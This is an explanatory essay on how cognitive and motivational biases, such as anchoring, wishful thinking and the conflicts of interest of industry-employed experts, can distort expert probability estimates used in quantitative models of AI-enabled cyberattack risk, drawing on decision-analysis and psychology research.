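# Motivational and cognitive biases in expert estimates of AI risk

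## How do expert judgments become numbers in an AI risk model?

An AI risk model is a step-by-step account of how something an AI system can do might lead to harm, with a number for each step. Regulators and AI companies want such models so they can set limits on risk and decide which systems to release. Most of the numbers are experts' estimates of how likely each step is, and few come from counting past events. Decision analysts, who study how people choose under uncertainty, sort the errors in such judgments into cognitive biases, which come from how people process information, and motivational biases, which come from what people stand to gain or want to be true. Where either kind could enter an estimate of AI risk depends on how modellers collect the judgments and what they then do with them.

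### Why the models need judgment

An engineer who wants to know how often a type of valve sticks can look up the maintenance records, but no similar records exist for most of the quantities in an AI risk model. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives the example of a ransomware attack on a regional hospital, in which criminals lock up the hospital's data and demand payment. Nobody can run controlled experiments on real attackers to find out how often they would succeed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for the gravest AI risks, the catastrophes the models are meant to anticipate have not happened.

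Tests of AI systems provide only part of the information a risk model needs. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems, can show that a system is able to find a flaw in a piece of software, but not how many criminals will use that ability, against whom, or how successfully. Jackson and colleagues regard the growing reliance on experts as partly a way to make up for this limitation.

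Modellers therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts when there is too little data to calculate them. Its structure distinguishes it from asking a knowledgeable colleague for a guess. In *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a 1990 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Meyer and Booker reserve the term "expert judgment" for data gathered deliberately and with attention to what psychologists know about thinking and communication. In the nuclear industry, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over a number of years for one risk assessment of five American plants.

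### What the numbers mean

A probability in such a model is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects an event given what they know. Two competent experts can assign different probabilities to the same event without either making an arithmetic error.

Degrees of belief can be checked if there are enough of them. An expert is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in five of the events they rate at 20% come true. The same applies to ranges. In an example from *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017), an expert who is 70% sure of each of ten ranges should find the true value inside seven of them. This check needs known outcomes, which models of catastrophic AI risk lack. As the next best option, Hemming and colleagues recommend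 testing experts on carefully made questions with known answers. Good results are somewhat reassuring, but an expert may be well calibrated about things that have happened often and badly calibrated about things that have never happened.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another has happened. Mathematicians write the probability of B given A as P(B | A), and the probability that both happen is

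P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The same rule applies to longer chains, with each step's probability conditional on all the earlier steps. This matters because a gang skilled enough to break into a company's network is more likely than the average gang to find its way around once inside. An expert who forgets the condition and estimates the second step for gangs in general will give too low a number, making the product of the probabilities too low as well.

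### From a scenario to a total

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out one current method in six steps. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. A panel of human experts assessed only one of these, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms, which illustrates the method well.

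The first step is to choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. The second is to break the scenario into factors that somebody could estimate. There are four sorts: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to get through every stage, and how much damage a success does. Multiplied together, they give the expected damage per year. (Both steps involve choices that can tilt the result before anyone has given a number.)

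Third comes the baseline, the level of risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. Here the modellers lean on incident reports and crime statistics where they can, but the statistics run out quickly. To find the number of criminal groups in the ransomware scenario, they started from roughly 700 affiliates of ransomware suppliers. They took about 200 of these to be well-organised groups, supposed that 40% of those went after firms of the right size, and made two more cuts of the same sort. That left ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40. The stages of the attack got similar treatment. The modellers put the chance of breaking in at 60%, of running malicious code at 50%, of gaining an administrator's powers at 70%, and so on. For running malicious code they thought anything from 20% to 90% was credible. The eight most likely values from the break-in to the removal of stolen data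 multiply to about 8%. (Scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no baseline of this kind, since without the AI there is no scenario.)

In the fourth step, the modellers pick indicators of what AI systems can do. They used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). The fifth step is the elicitation. An expert looks at one task from a benchmark, supposes that it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, and estimates how likely attackers with that system would be to get through this stage. The expert repeats this for harder and harder tasks, and the answers show how risk rises with ability. The difference from the baseline is the "uplift", the estimated effect of AI on that stage.

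In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the probability of a single stage, the creation and deployment of malware by a criminal group. Professional forecasters had supplied a baseline of 25%. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI systems of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a system that could solve even the hardest Cybench tasks. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, and they rest on very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded two sets of answers because the experts had misunderstood the question.

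### The IDEA protocol

Both the pilot and the larger study collected their estimates using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In the Delphi method, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own.

In the first round, each expert investigates the question and answers privately. Experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how sure they are that the true value lies between the two limits. The extremes come first to make experts think about how things could turn out differently before they settle on a number. Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the analyst then widens or narrows the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert guesses 200 attacks a year, gives a range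 of 140 to 290, and is 60% sure of it. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60, and the range becomes 120 to 320.

The experts then discuss the results with a facilitator, who asks for the reasons behind the high and low estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence, and the experts are under no pressure to agree. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines these, usually by taking a simple average.

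Discussion can correct one expert's large error and still leave the group's estimate well off. Hemming and colleagues asked one group to estimate the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that it raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average dropped to 0.32, still more than double the true figure of 0.14. A mistake that most of the group shares does not stand out on the chart, so the facilitator has no reason to ask about it.

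The protocol is demanding. For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and give a range and reasons for each estimate. Despite this care, one expert gave a figure three times lower than the factor's baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

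### How the numbers combine

The sixth step combines the separate estimates into a total. The modellers fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range, so that values near the best guess are the most probable. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from that expert's curve for every factor, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. This process, called a Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible totals.

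The core of the calculation is a multiplication, so different patterns of error affect the result very differently. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers for an invented scenario, in which a criminal group tries to use an AI system to cut off a town's water.

| Step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded | Original estimate | Every estimate a fifth lower | Two a fifth lower, two a fifth higher |
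|---|---|---|---|
| The group gets hold of a capable AI system | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It breaks into the water company's network | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| It reaches the controls of the pumps | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| It stops the supply for more than a day | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| **All four** | **1.2%** | **0.5%** | **1.1%** |

Lowering each of the four estimates by a fifth cuts the final figure by well over half, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. With ten steps, only about a tenth of the original figure would remain. Overestimates compound too. If every estimate is a fifth too high, the final figure is 2.5%, about five times what someone would get by estimating a fifth too low at every step.

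Independent errors usually distort the total less than errors that all lean the same way. Suppose each of the four estimates is equally likely to be a fifth too high or a fifth too low, independently of the other three. Of the sixteen possible combinations, fourteen give a total between 0.7% and 1.7%, and the average over all sixteen is exactly 1.2%. Only one combination, in which all four estimates are too low, gives the 0.5% that a consistent downward lean produces every time.

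None of the shaded numbers would look odd to a reviewer. The ransomware modellers themselves allowed anything from 20% to 90% for a single stage, so two experts who say 0.32 and 0.40 are well within the range of honest disagreement.

In the ransomware study, modest gaps between estimates added up to a large one. Murray and colleagues also had a language model play the part of the experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Yet the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some places more than ten times the language model's. Part of that difference comes from the long upper tail of the human estimates, which raised their average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the smaller gaps adding up.

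Murray and colleagues acknowledge that expert opinion can reflect personal biases, and they try to limit their effect by using several experts and a structured protocol. Averaging the experts' estimates reduces independent errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the panel shares.

The way the steps are combined has a related weakness. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Murray and colleagues partly address this by making each estimate conditional on the previous stage and on the same benchmark score. This accounts for links between the events, but not for the linked errors that arise whenever one person with one outlook answers all the questions.

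### What experts may have at stake

An outside stake could push all of an expert's answers in the same direction. Such a stake is anything the expert gains or loses from the event or from the published estimate, apart from payment for accuracy. People who know enough about AI to estimate its risks usually work in the field. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, required panellists to have at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk, or two years in a relevant job at an AI research lab, governance or safety organisation, government AI agency, policy think tank or university.

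An expert's personal stakes can favour a high or a low estimate. An employee of an AI company may own shares in it, and a high estimate that led to strict regulation could reduce both the value of those shares and the employee's salary. A researcher at a safety organisation may depend on donors who give because they think the danger is great, and a low estimate could make the next grant harder to win. Experts who have publicly warned of catastrophe, or publicly dismissed the idea, would find it awkward to publish a number that contradicts what they said. Colleagues and friends often share a hopeful or fearful view of AI, and an expert who departs from it may lose standing with them. Some people have several of these stakes at once. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company may own its shares and also have a career that depends on the belief that its products are dangerous.

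## How do decision analysts separate the two kinds of bias?

In the 1970s, the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) interviewed experts on subjects from military strategy to the exploration of Mars and turned their judgments into probabilities. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) described the group's methods. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gave a fuller account and divided the sources of bias into motivational and cognitive. Later writers kept the two names but changed what they cover, so an estimate can count as biased under one scheme but not under another.

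### A gap between answer and knowledge

The SRI analysts assumed that an expert has some underlying knowledge of a quantity, and that the interviewer's job is to obtain a probability distribution that describes that knowledge. They defined bias as any discrepancy, conscious or not, between the expert's answers and an accurate description of what the expert knows. By this definition, an estimate can be wrong without being biased. For example, a geologist who has seen only misleading rock samples and faithfully reports what they suggest has no bias.

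In the manual, motivational biases are adjustments that experts make to their answers because they see a reward for giving a particular answer. A project manager may overstate how well a new project will perform to keep the funding. A sales manager may understate next year's sales because he will look better if actual sales beat his forecast. Another expert may hide how unsure he is because he feels that someone in his position ought to know.

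The manual's first example of a cognitive bias is an expert who leans towards the latest news because it is the easiest to recall. Staël von Holstein and Matheson point out that an honest expert, meaning one with no motivational bias, may still have cognitive biases. They compare the problem to judging distance by eye. People use haze as a cue, so they overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on a clear day. Few people know they do this, and knowing it doesn't change how far away an object looks, although a pilot can learn to allow for it.

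Most of the manual's chapter on bias draws on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who consulted for SRI. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) had described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that usually work well but produce predictable errors. One is representativeness, judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles the class. Another is availability, judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. The SRI manual gives the example of a nuclear reactor accident, which may seem more probable than it is because its consequences would be so dramatic.

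The third shortcut is anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman gave people an arbitrary starting number and asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who started from 10, and 45 among those who started from 65. People can also supply their own anchor. One group of high school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. Their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there.

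Anchoring can also affect estimates of a whole chain of events. In one experiment, most people chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing it each time, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws had a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the single draw, at 50%, was the better bet. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough. An expert who guesses the overall probability of a cyberattack with many stages could overestimate it in the same way, even without any hopes or fears about the outcome.

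Tversky and Kahneman distinguished these errors from wishful thinking, noting that several occurred even when participants earned rewards for correct answers. The argument works well for questions about African countries and marbles, because participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another. It doesn't show how people use the same shortcuts when they do have such a reason.

### Two standards of correctness

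Meyer and Booker, in their handbook for the nuclear regulator, measure the two kinds of bias against different standards. An answer has a motivational bias if it differs from what the expert thinks, for example because a remark by the interviewer led the expert to say something else. Cognitive bias is judged by the rules of logic and probability. Suppose an expert gives probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% to three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen. The answer is biased because the probabilities should add up to 100%, even if they accurately reflect what the expert thinks.

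Meyer and Booker trace these standards to different disciplines. Psychologists and cultural anthropologists want to record an expert's thinking as it is, so they see the interviewer as the main danger. Decision analysts and statisticians want to improve the expert's thinking, so they look for places where the expert breaks the rules.

Their list of cognitive biases contains anchoring, availability, inconsistency and the underestimation of uncertainty. Their motivational list is broader than SRI's. It includes wishful thinking, which they also call conflict of interest, social pressure from colleagues, employers or the interviewer, and errors by the people who collect and analyse the answers. In one of their examples, an engineer, an economist and a decision analyst met the same military experts about a manufacturing problem. The engineer saw it as an engineering problem, the economist as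 a cost-benefit problem, and the decision analyst as a decision theory problem. Each thought the experts had confirmed her view.

Inconsistency was the most common bias in the projects Meyer and Booker worked on, followed by anchoring. They noticed wishful thinking in only a few projects, where managers had to forecast whether their own work would meet its deadlines. This may be partly because interviewers can detect inconsistency from contradictions in the transcript, whereas wishful thinking may leave no visible sign.

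Some wishful experts would meet both standards. Suppose a manager believes her project has a 90% chance of finishing on time and a 10% chance of finishing late, and she believes this because she badly wants it to finish on time. She reports what she thinks, and her probabilities add up to 100%. To find the bias, an analyst would have to know what she would have concluded from the same evidence if she hadn't cared about the result, which is much harder to establish than whether her probabilities add up.

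### A catalogue of 26 biases

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) give the most detailed version of the division in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*. They define a cognitive bias as a systematic discrepancy between a person's answer and the correct answer according to a formal rule. In a motivational bias, judgments are "influenced by the desirability or undesirability of events, consequences, outcomes, or choices". Under this definition, a wish about the world is enough to create a motivational bias, whereas the SRI manual required the expert to expect a reward for the answer. Their examples include bidders who understate the cost of a project to win the contract, and estimates of how long software will take to write, which are often too optimistic even when nobody is pressing for a low figure.

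They then sort the cognitive biases by how hard they are to correct. Nine are easy, because people accept that they have made a mistake once they see the logic, or because the analyst can split the question into parts. These include:

- the conjunction fallacy, which is rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone;
- base-rate neglect, which is ignoring how common something is in general and going by the details of the case;
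- insensitivity to sample size, which is thinking an extreme average as likely in a large sample as in a small one.

Twelve cognitive biases are hard to correct, including anchoring, availability and overconfidence, which people continue to show after training. The equalizing bias, also among the twelve, is a tendency to spread probability too evenly over the outcomes the analyst has listed. With the splitting bias, an expert's probabilities change when the analyst divides up the possible causes of a failure differently. Some of the twelve concern the weights that decision makers give to their objectives, so they matter less to someone who is only estimating the probability of an attack.

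The five motivational biases have no such subdivision, since Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all of them hard to correct.

| Motivational bias | What happens | Evidence cited in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Affect-influenced bias | A feeling for or against an outcome or option colours the judgment | Several studies of how people judge the good and bad consequences of hazards |
| Confirmation bias | A desire to confirm a belief makes people unconsciously selective in gathering and using evidence | Many experiments, and cases from medicine, the courts and science |
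| Desirability of a positive event, or wishful thinking | Wanting an outcome makes it seem more likely | Games of chance, expert forecasts, and the cost and duration of projects |
| Undesirability of a negative event | A desire to be cautious affects estimates of harm | Mostly judgments about events in people's own lives, with some expert forecasts and official risk assessments |
| Desirability of options | Favouring a choice shifts probabilities, consequences or weights in its favour | Anecdotes only |

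The event a person hopes for and the decision they want can separately bias their estimate. Someone who hopes that criminals will never use AI to attack a hospital may underestimate the chance that they will, which is ordinary wishful thinking. Someone who wants a company to release its new AI system may underestimate the same chance because a high number would count against the release. This second bias, called the desirability of options, can also affect which alternatives are considered, since people may leave out rivals of the one they prefer.

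This is the most worrying of the five for an estimate that will help decide whether a company can release a product, and it also has the weakest evidence. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotes, such as biased estimates in risk assessments at Defra, the British environment department. They found no experiments, so their survey gives no basis for saying whether the bias is large or small.

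The claim that all motivational biases are hard to correct had also received little testing. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call the testing of remedies for these biases "a virtually unexplored field". Of the techniques analysts used, only scoring rules, which reward experts for accuracy, had been tested in experiments, and they describe the results as mixed. They also assume that organisations can deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest by choosing their experts carefully. This is harder in AI, which has few knowledgeable outsiders to choose from.

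*Individual and group biases in value and uncertainty judgments* (2018), a later book chapter, keeps the basic division between cognitive and motivational biases in individuals, and adds biases that arise when experts make judgments in groups.

### Cases that fit badly

Confirmation bias is hard to classify. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call it motivational because they think it comes from a desire to confirm one's belief. Meyer and Booker describe much the same behaviour in experts, who notice data that support what they believe and miss data that contradict it. They class it as a cognitive bias because they see it as part of how people process information. But if an interviewer does the same thing and so misreports the expert, Meyer and Booker call the result motivational bias.

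Confirmation bias can be cognitive or motivational, because the term describes how people handle evidence and leaves the reason open. An analyst who expects AI to be of little use to people who write malware might search only for incidents that fit her theory, because those are what it brings to mind. She has no stake in the answer and would happily change her mind. A colleague who has been saying the same thing in public for years might come across a counterexample and spend the afternoon looking for faults in it. Both end up with one-sided evidence, but her bias is cognitive, while his is motivational because he has a public position to protect.

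Affect, a general feeling of liking or disliking, raises a different difficulty. Disliking a technology isn't the same as wanting it to be dangerous. A person who dreads nuclear power has nothing to gain from a high probability of an accident, and would presumably be relieved to learn that it was low. The feeling seems to work as a quick cue to how risky the technology is. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, and on this account it is a cognitive bias, like availability. It fits the broad 2015 definition of a motivational bias only because anything people dislike is, in a sense, undesirable to them. A clearer case of motivation would be a campaigner who wants a high estimate because it would help to close a nuclear plant.

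The undesirability bias shows that a label may not even fix the direction of the error. In their table of motivational biases, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe it as a desire to be cautious about harm, and they cite official risk assessments that build a conservative figure into every step. Caution of this kind pushes estimates of harm up. In their discussion of probability estimates, they also describe the bias as giving undesirable events lower probabilities, which pushes them down. A reviewer who knew only that an estimate of AI-enabled attacks had an "undesirability bias" couldn't tell which way to correct it. (A deliberately high figure may not be an error at all, if the people who chose it judged that underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it.)

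A reviewer cannot infer the cause of an error from the error itself. The project manager and the sales manager in the SRI manual both have motivational biases, but one guesses high and the other guesses low. Two experts may also give the same overly narrow range for different reasons, one because he anchored on a best guess and adjusted too little, the other because he felt that admitting doubt would look bad.

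Both kinds of bias may sometimes affect the same judgment. Social psychologists long argued over whether people explain their successes and failures in flattering ways because of a motive or because of how they ordinarily process information. Anderson and Slusher (1986) proposed a two-stage model in which a motive influences which knowledge people draw on, and people then use that knowledge to choose an explanation. A probability estimate could go wrong in a similar way. An employee who hopes for a product's release might, because of that hope, think first of the safety tests it passed. She might then judge the danger to be small because examples of failure don't come to mind, which is the availability heuristic.

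The 2015 catalogue is compatible with this idea. Besides sorting biases into motivational and cognitive, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt sort them by psychological origin, using an older scheme by the psychologist Hal Arkes. They trace all five motivational biases to automatic mental associations, the same origin they give for availability and overconfidence, and do not treat motivation as a separate mental mechanism.

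### Distorted beliefs and distorted reports

The term "motivational bias" also covers two different problems. One is a distorted belief, where a wish has shifted the probability an expert sincerely holds, and the other is a distorted report, where the expert states a different probability from the one he or she holds.

To separate them, let *p* be the probability that the expert would reach from the same information without the wish or the stake, *b* the probability the expert believes, and *r* the probability the expert reports. The whole motivational error is then

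r − p = (b − p) + (r − b),

where b − p is the distortion of the belief and r − b the distortion of the report. The value of *p* need not be correct. An expert with no stake may still anchor on a bad number, and that cognitive error is already part of *p*.

The four experts in the following table are invented. Each estimates the chance that a new AI system will contribute to a serious cyberattack within a year. Ana, Ben and Chloe work for the company that makes the system. Dev is a safety researcher whose career depends on the danger being real, but who doesn't want to look like an alarmist.

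| Expert | Would conclude without a stake (*p*) | Believes (*b*) | Reports (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Ben | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Chloe | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Dev | 10% | 15% | 10% |

The analyst sees only the last column. Ana, Ben and Chloe appear to agree, although Ana is hiding her opinion, Ben is sincere, and Chloe has talked herself into a somewhat lower estimate and then reported one lower still. A confidential interview might bring Ana up to 10%, but Ben would still say 2%. Dev's number looks unbiased because his two distortions cancel out, so his estimate would get worse if a promise of anonymity persuaded him to say what he really thinks.

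The older definitions mostly concern what experts report, rather than what they believe. The SRI manual allows for unconscious adjustments, but the project manager, the sales manager and the expert who hides his doubts in its examples all shape their answers for an audience. Staël von Holstein and Matheson call an expert without motivational bias "honest", which leaves little room for Ben, who is honest and biased. Meyer and Booker judge motivational bias against the expert's own thinking, so their definition would also cover Ana but not Ben. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's definition covers both, but they use one name for two problems. A bidder who knowingly understates costs has given a distorted report, while a programmer who really expects to finish by Friday may have a distorted belief.

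One kind of bias can also turn into the other. Meyer and Booker describe an interviewer who asks whether an expert used a particular intermediate step in solving a problem. The expert says yes, although he didn't, and may then use that step on later problems. Similarly, an employee who repeats her company's low estimate of a risk at many meetings may know at first that it is lower than her own, but later come to believe it.

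## How can a stake change what an honest expert believes?

Ben, the invented employee, sincerely puts the danger of his company's AI system at 2%. If the evidence he has seen supports 10%, his stake in the company must have changed his conclusion without his noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. The standard account comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), in which the social psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed several decades of experiments. She argued that people's wishes affect which memories, rules and pieces of evidence they use, and that they then reason from these in the usual way.

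### Accuracy goals and directional goals

A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. Many people have both goals, like a patient who wants to know what is wrong with her and also wants to be well.

Experimenters create an accuracy goal by raising the stakes of a wrong answer without making any one answer more attractive, for example by telling people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. In the studies Kunda reviewed, people with such a goal thought harder, anchored less when judging probabilities, and were less overconfident. In two of the studies, the warning worked only if people received it before they saw the evidence. Accuracy goals did little to reduce errors when people had no better method to use, as with errors from the availability heuristic.

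Directional goals have limits too. According to Kunda, people who want a certain conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion "only to the extent that reason permits" (the plausibility constraint). They feel objective because they don't notice that they searched their memories one-sidedly, or that they might have made an equally good case for the opposite view if they had wanted to.

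An experiment by Klein and Kunda shows how a stake can bias people's judgment and how evidence limits that bias. People saw a man answer a set of history questions perfectly. Some expected to be his partner in a trivia game, and others expected to play against him. His future opponents rated his ability lower than his future partners did. They also thought that the average student was better at history and that luck mattered more, and both beliefs made his score less impressive. Yet even his opponents rated him above average, because a perfect score was hard to explain away.

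People also need information they can use to justify what they want to believe. In several studies, people who expected to interact with someone rated that person as more likable. The effect did not appear in a study of white men who expected to date a white woman and knew little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours. Kunda attributes this to the men having nothing from which to build a favourable case. Experts on AI risk have plenty of material, including benchmark scores, incident reports and long arguments on both sides. They also have few known outcomes that could prove them wrong, so the plausibility constraint is probably weak for them.

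### From memory to the choice of comparison

A wish can affect a judgment as soon as a person tries to remember what they know. In one experiment, researchers persuaded some students that introverts do better in life and others that extraverts do, then asked them all to recall their own past behaviour. Those persuaded of the advantages of introversion recalled more introverted behaviour, and a further study found that such memories came to them faster. The students didn't have to invent anything, since most people have been both shy and outgoing at some time. Similarly, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports that people in a simulated pay dispute remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side.

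People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than evidence they welcome. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Both groups found more faults, such as a small sample or missing controls, in the study that contradicted their view. The objections were reasonable, but whether people raised them depended on a study's result rather than its method.

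This experiment doesn't prove that a wish was responsible, because a person with good reasons to think that the death penalty deters crime also has some reason to suspect a study that finds otherwise. Kunda tried to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. Prior beliefs alone can't easily explain these results.

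What people want to be true can also affect when they stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News describes an experiment from Peter Ditto and David Lopez's *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) in which people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. Those who liked him kept turning cards in search of something good to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

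In another experiment, also summarised by Decision Science News, people put saliva on a strip of paper to test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The experimenters told some of them that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would turn green if they had the deficiency. The deficiency was invented, and the strip never changed colour. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again. They may also have had a legitimate reason for doing so, because a healthy student can reasonably doubt a test result that indicates she is ill. Kunda raised this problem about two earlier experiments that used an invented deficiency.

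What people want to be true can also influence which cases they choose for comparison. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a survey that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to name districts comparable to their own. The districts the unions named tended to pay teachers more than those the boards named. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), caution that the answers may have been strategic and that the survey was not an experiment. Similarly, a clever person estimating the danger of a new AI system could defend comparing it with earlier office software, which suggests a low number, or with nuclear weapons, which suggests a high one.

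Sometimes a wish even makes people follow a rule they would otherwise neglect. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. People learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cabs are, and most of them ignore the second number. Ginossar and Trope asked some people to answer as if they were the lawyer for the green cab company. They did use the number, and when green cabs were rare they gave much lower probabilities that the cab was green. By the rules of probability their reasoning had improved. An expert who cites a base rate only when it helps him may therefore look more careful than his colleagues. (Kunda notes that the experiment can't show whether the "lawyers" had searched for a helpful rule or had merely thought harder.)

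### One case file and two predictions

To show that a stake can change a belief, an experimenter needs people who differ only in what they want. Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues created these conditions with a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two people received the same 27 pages of testimony. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same file. Each guessed how much a real judge who read the file had awarded the motorcyclist. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Each paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

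In the 1995 version, which Autor sets out in detail, a guess within $5,000 of the award earned a one-dollar bonus. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Everybody had a role by the time the bargaining started, so the order should have made no difference if the role mattered only as a bargaining position. But pairs who learned their roles first were more likely to end without a settlement. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory with largely the same results. This fits Kunda's evidence that an accuracy goal has to be present before people see the information they will judge. It is also a problem for expert estimates of AI risk, because most experts already had their jobs and allegiances when they read the evidence.

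*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later version of the negotiation, in which 98 business students earned money or points towards their course grade for guessing the award accurately. In the ordinary condition, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the drivers', a gap of about 70% of the actual award of $30,560. More than a third of these pairs failed to settle.

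Other students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Their average gap was only $4,676, and 96% of the pairs settled. Babcock and colleagues conclude that people don't consider such weaknesses unless something prompts them to. In an earlier experiment, telling participants about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but thought that they themselves were immune.

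The students were assigned their roles at random, so neither prior beliefs nor expertise can explain the gap. Their guesses had no strategic value, and an honest guess was the most likely to earn the reward. The roles therefore seem to have distorted what the students believed, not just what they reported. The rewards were small, and the students were new to lawsuits. But experience may not help much, since *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, by Stark and Milyavsky, cites earlier research that found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness among both lawyers and law students when they represented a client.

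### Auditors who believe their own reports

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company's managers choose and pay the auditor. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most professionals don't notice the pressures that build up on them and sincerely think their judgments are sound. They call this process moral seduction. They argue that deliberate corruption is the exception, although after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, many people assumed that its auditors at Arthur Andersen had knowingly traded their honesty for money.

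In the first year of their four-year example, an auditor lets a client keep a barely permissible accounting practice. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond what is allowed, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they have done. The auditor's first decision was whether to object to something small, not whether to commit fraud.

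If this theory is right, a lack of incriminating documents is weak evidence that experts are unbiased. In hearings in 2000, the American financial regulator looked for an email or memo that would prove an auditor had knowingly distorted a report. The industry's representatives replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted. Moore and colleagues answer that an auditor with an unconscious bias never writes such a memo, because there is no corrupt intention to record. Similarly, a search of an AI company's emails could find nothing even if unconscious bias had led its staff to badly underestimate a danger.

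The 2006 article presents a theory and a case history, but no experiments of its own. Three of its four authors later published some. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21%. The difference is modest, but the groups' instructions differed only by a line in a hypothetical story. The auditors were also on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen.

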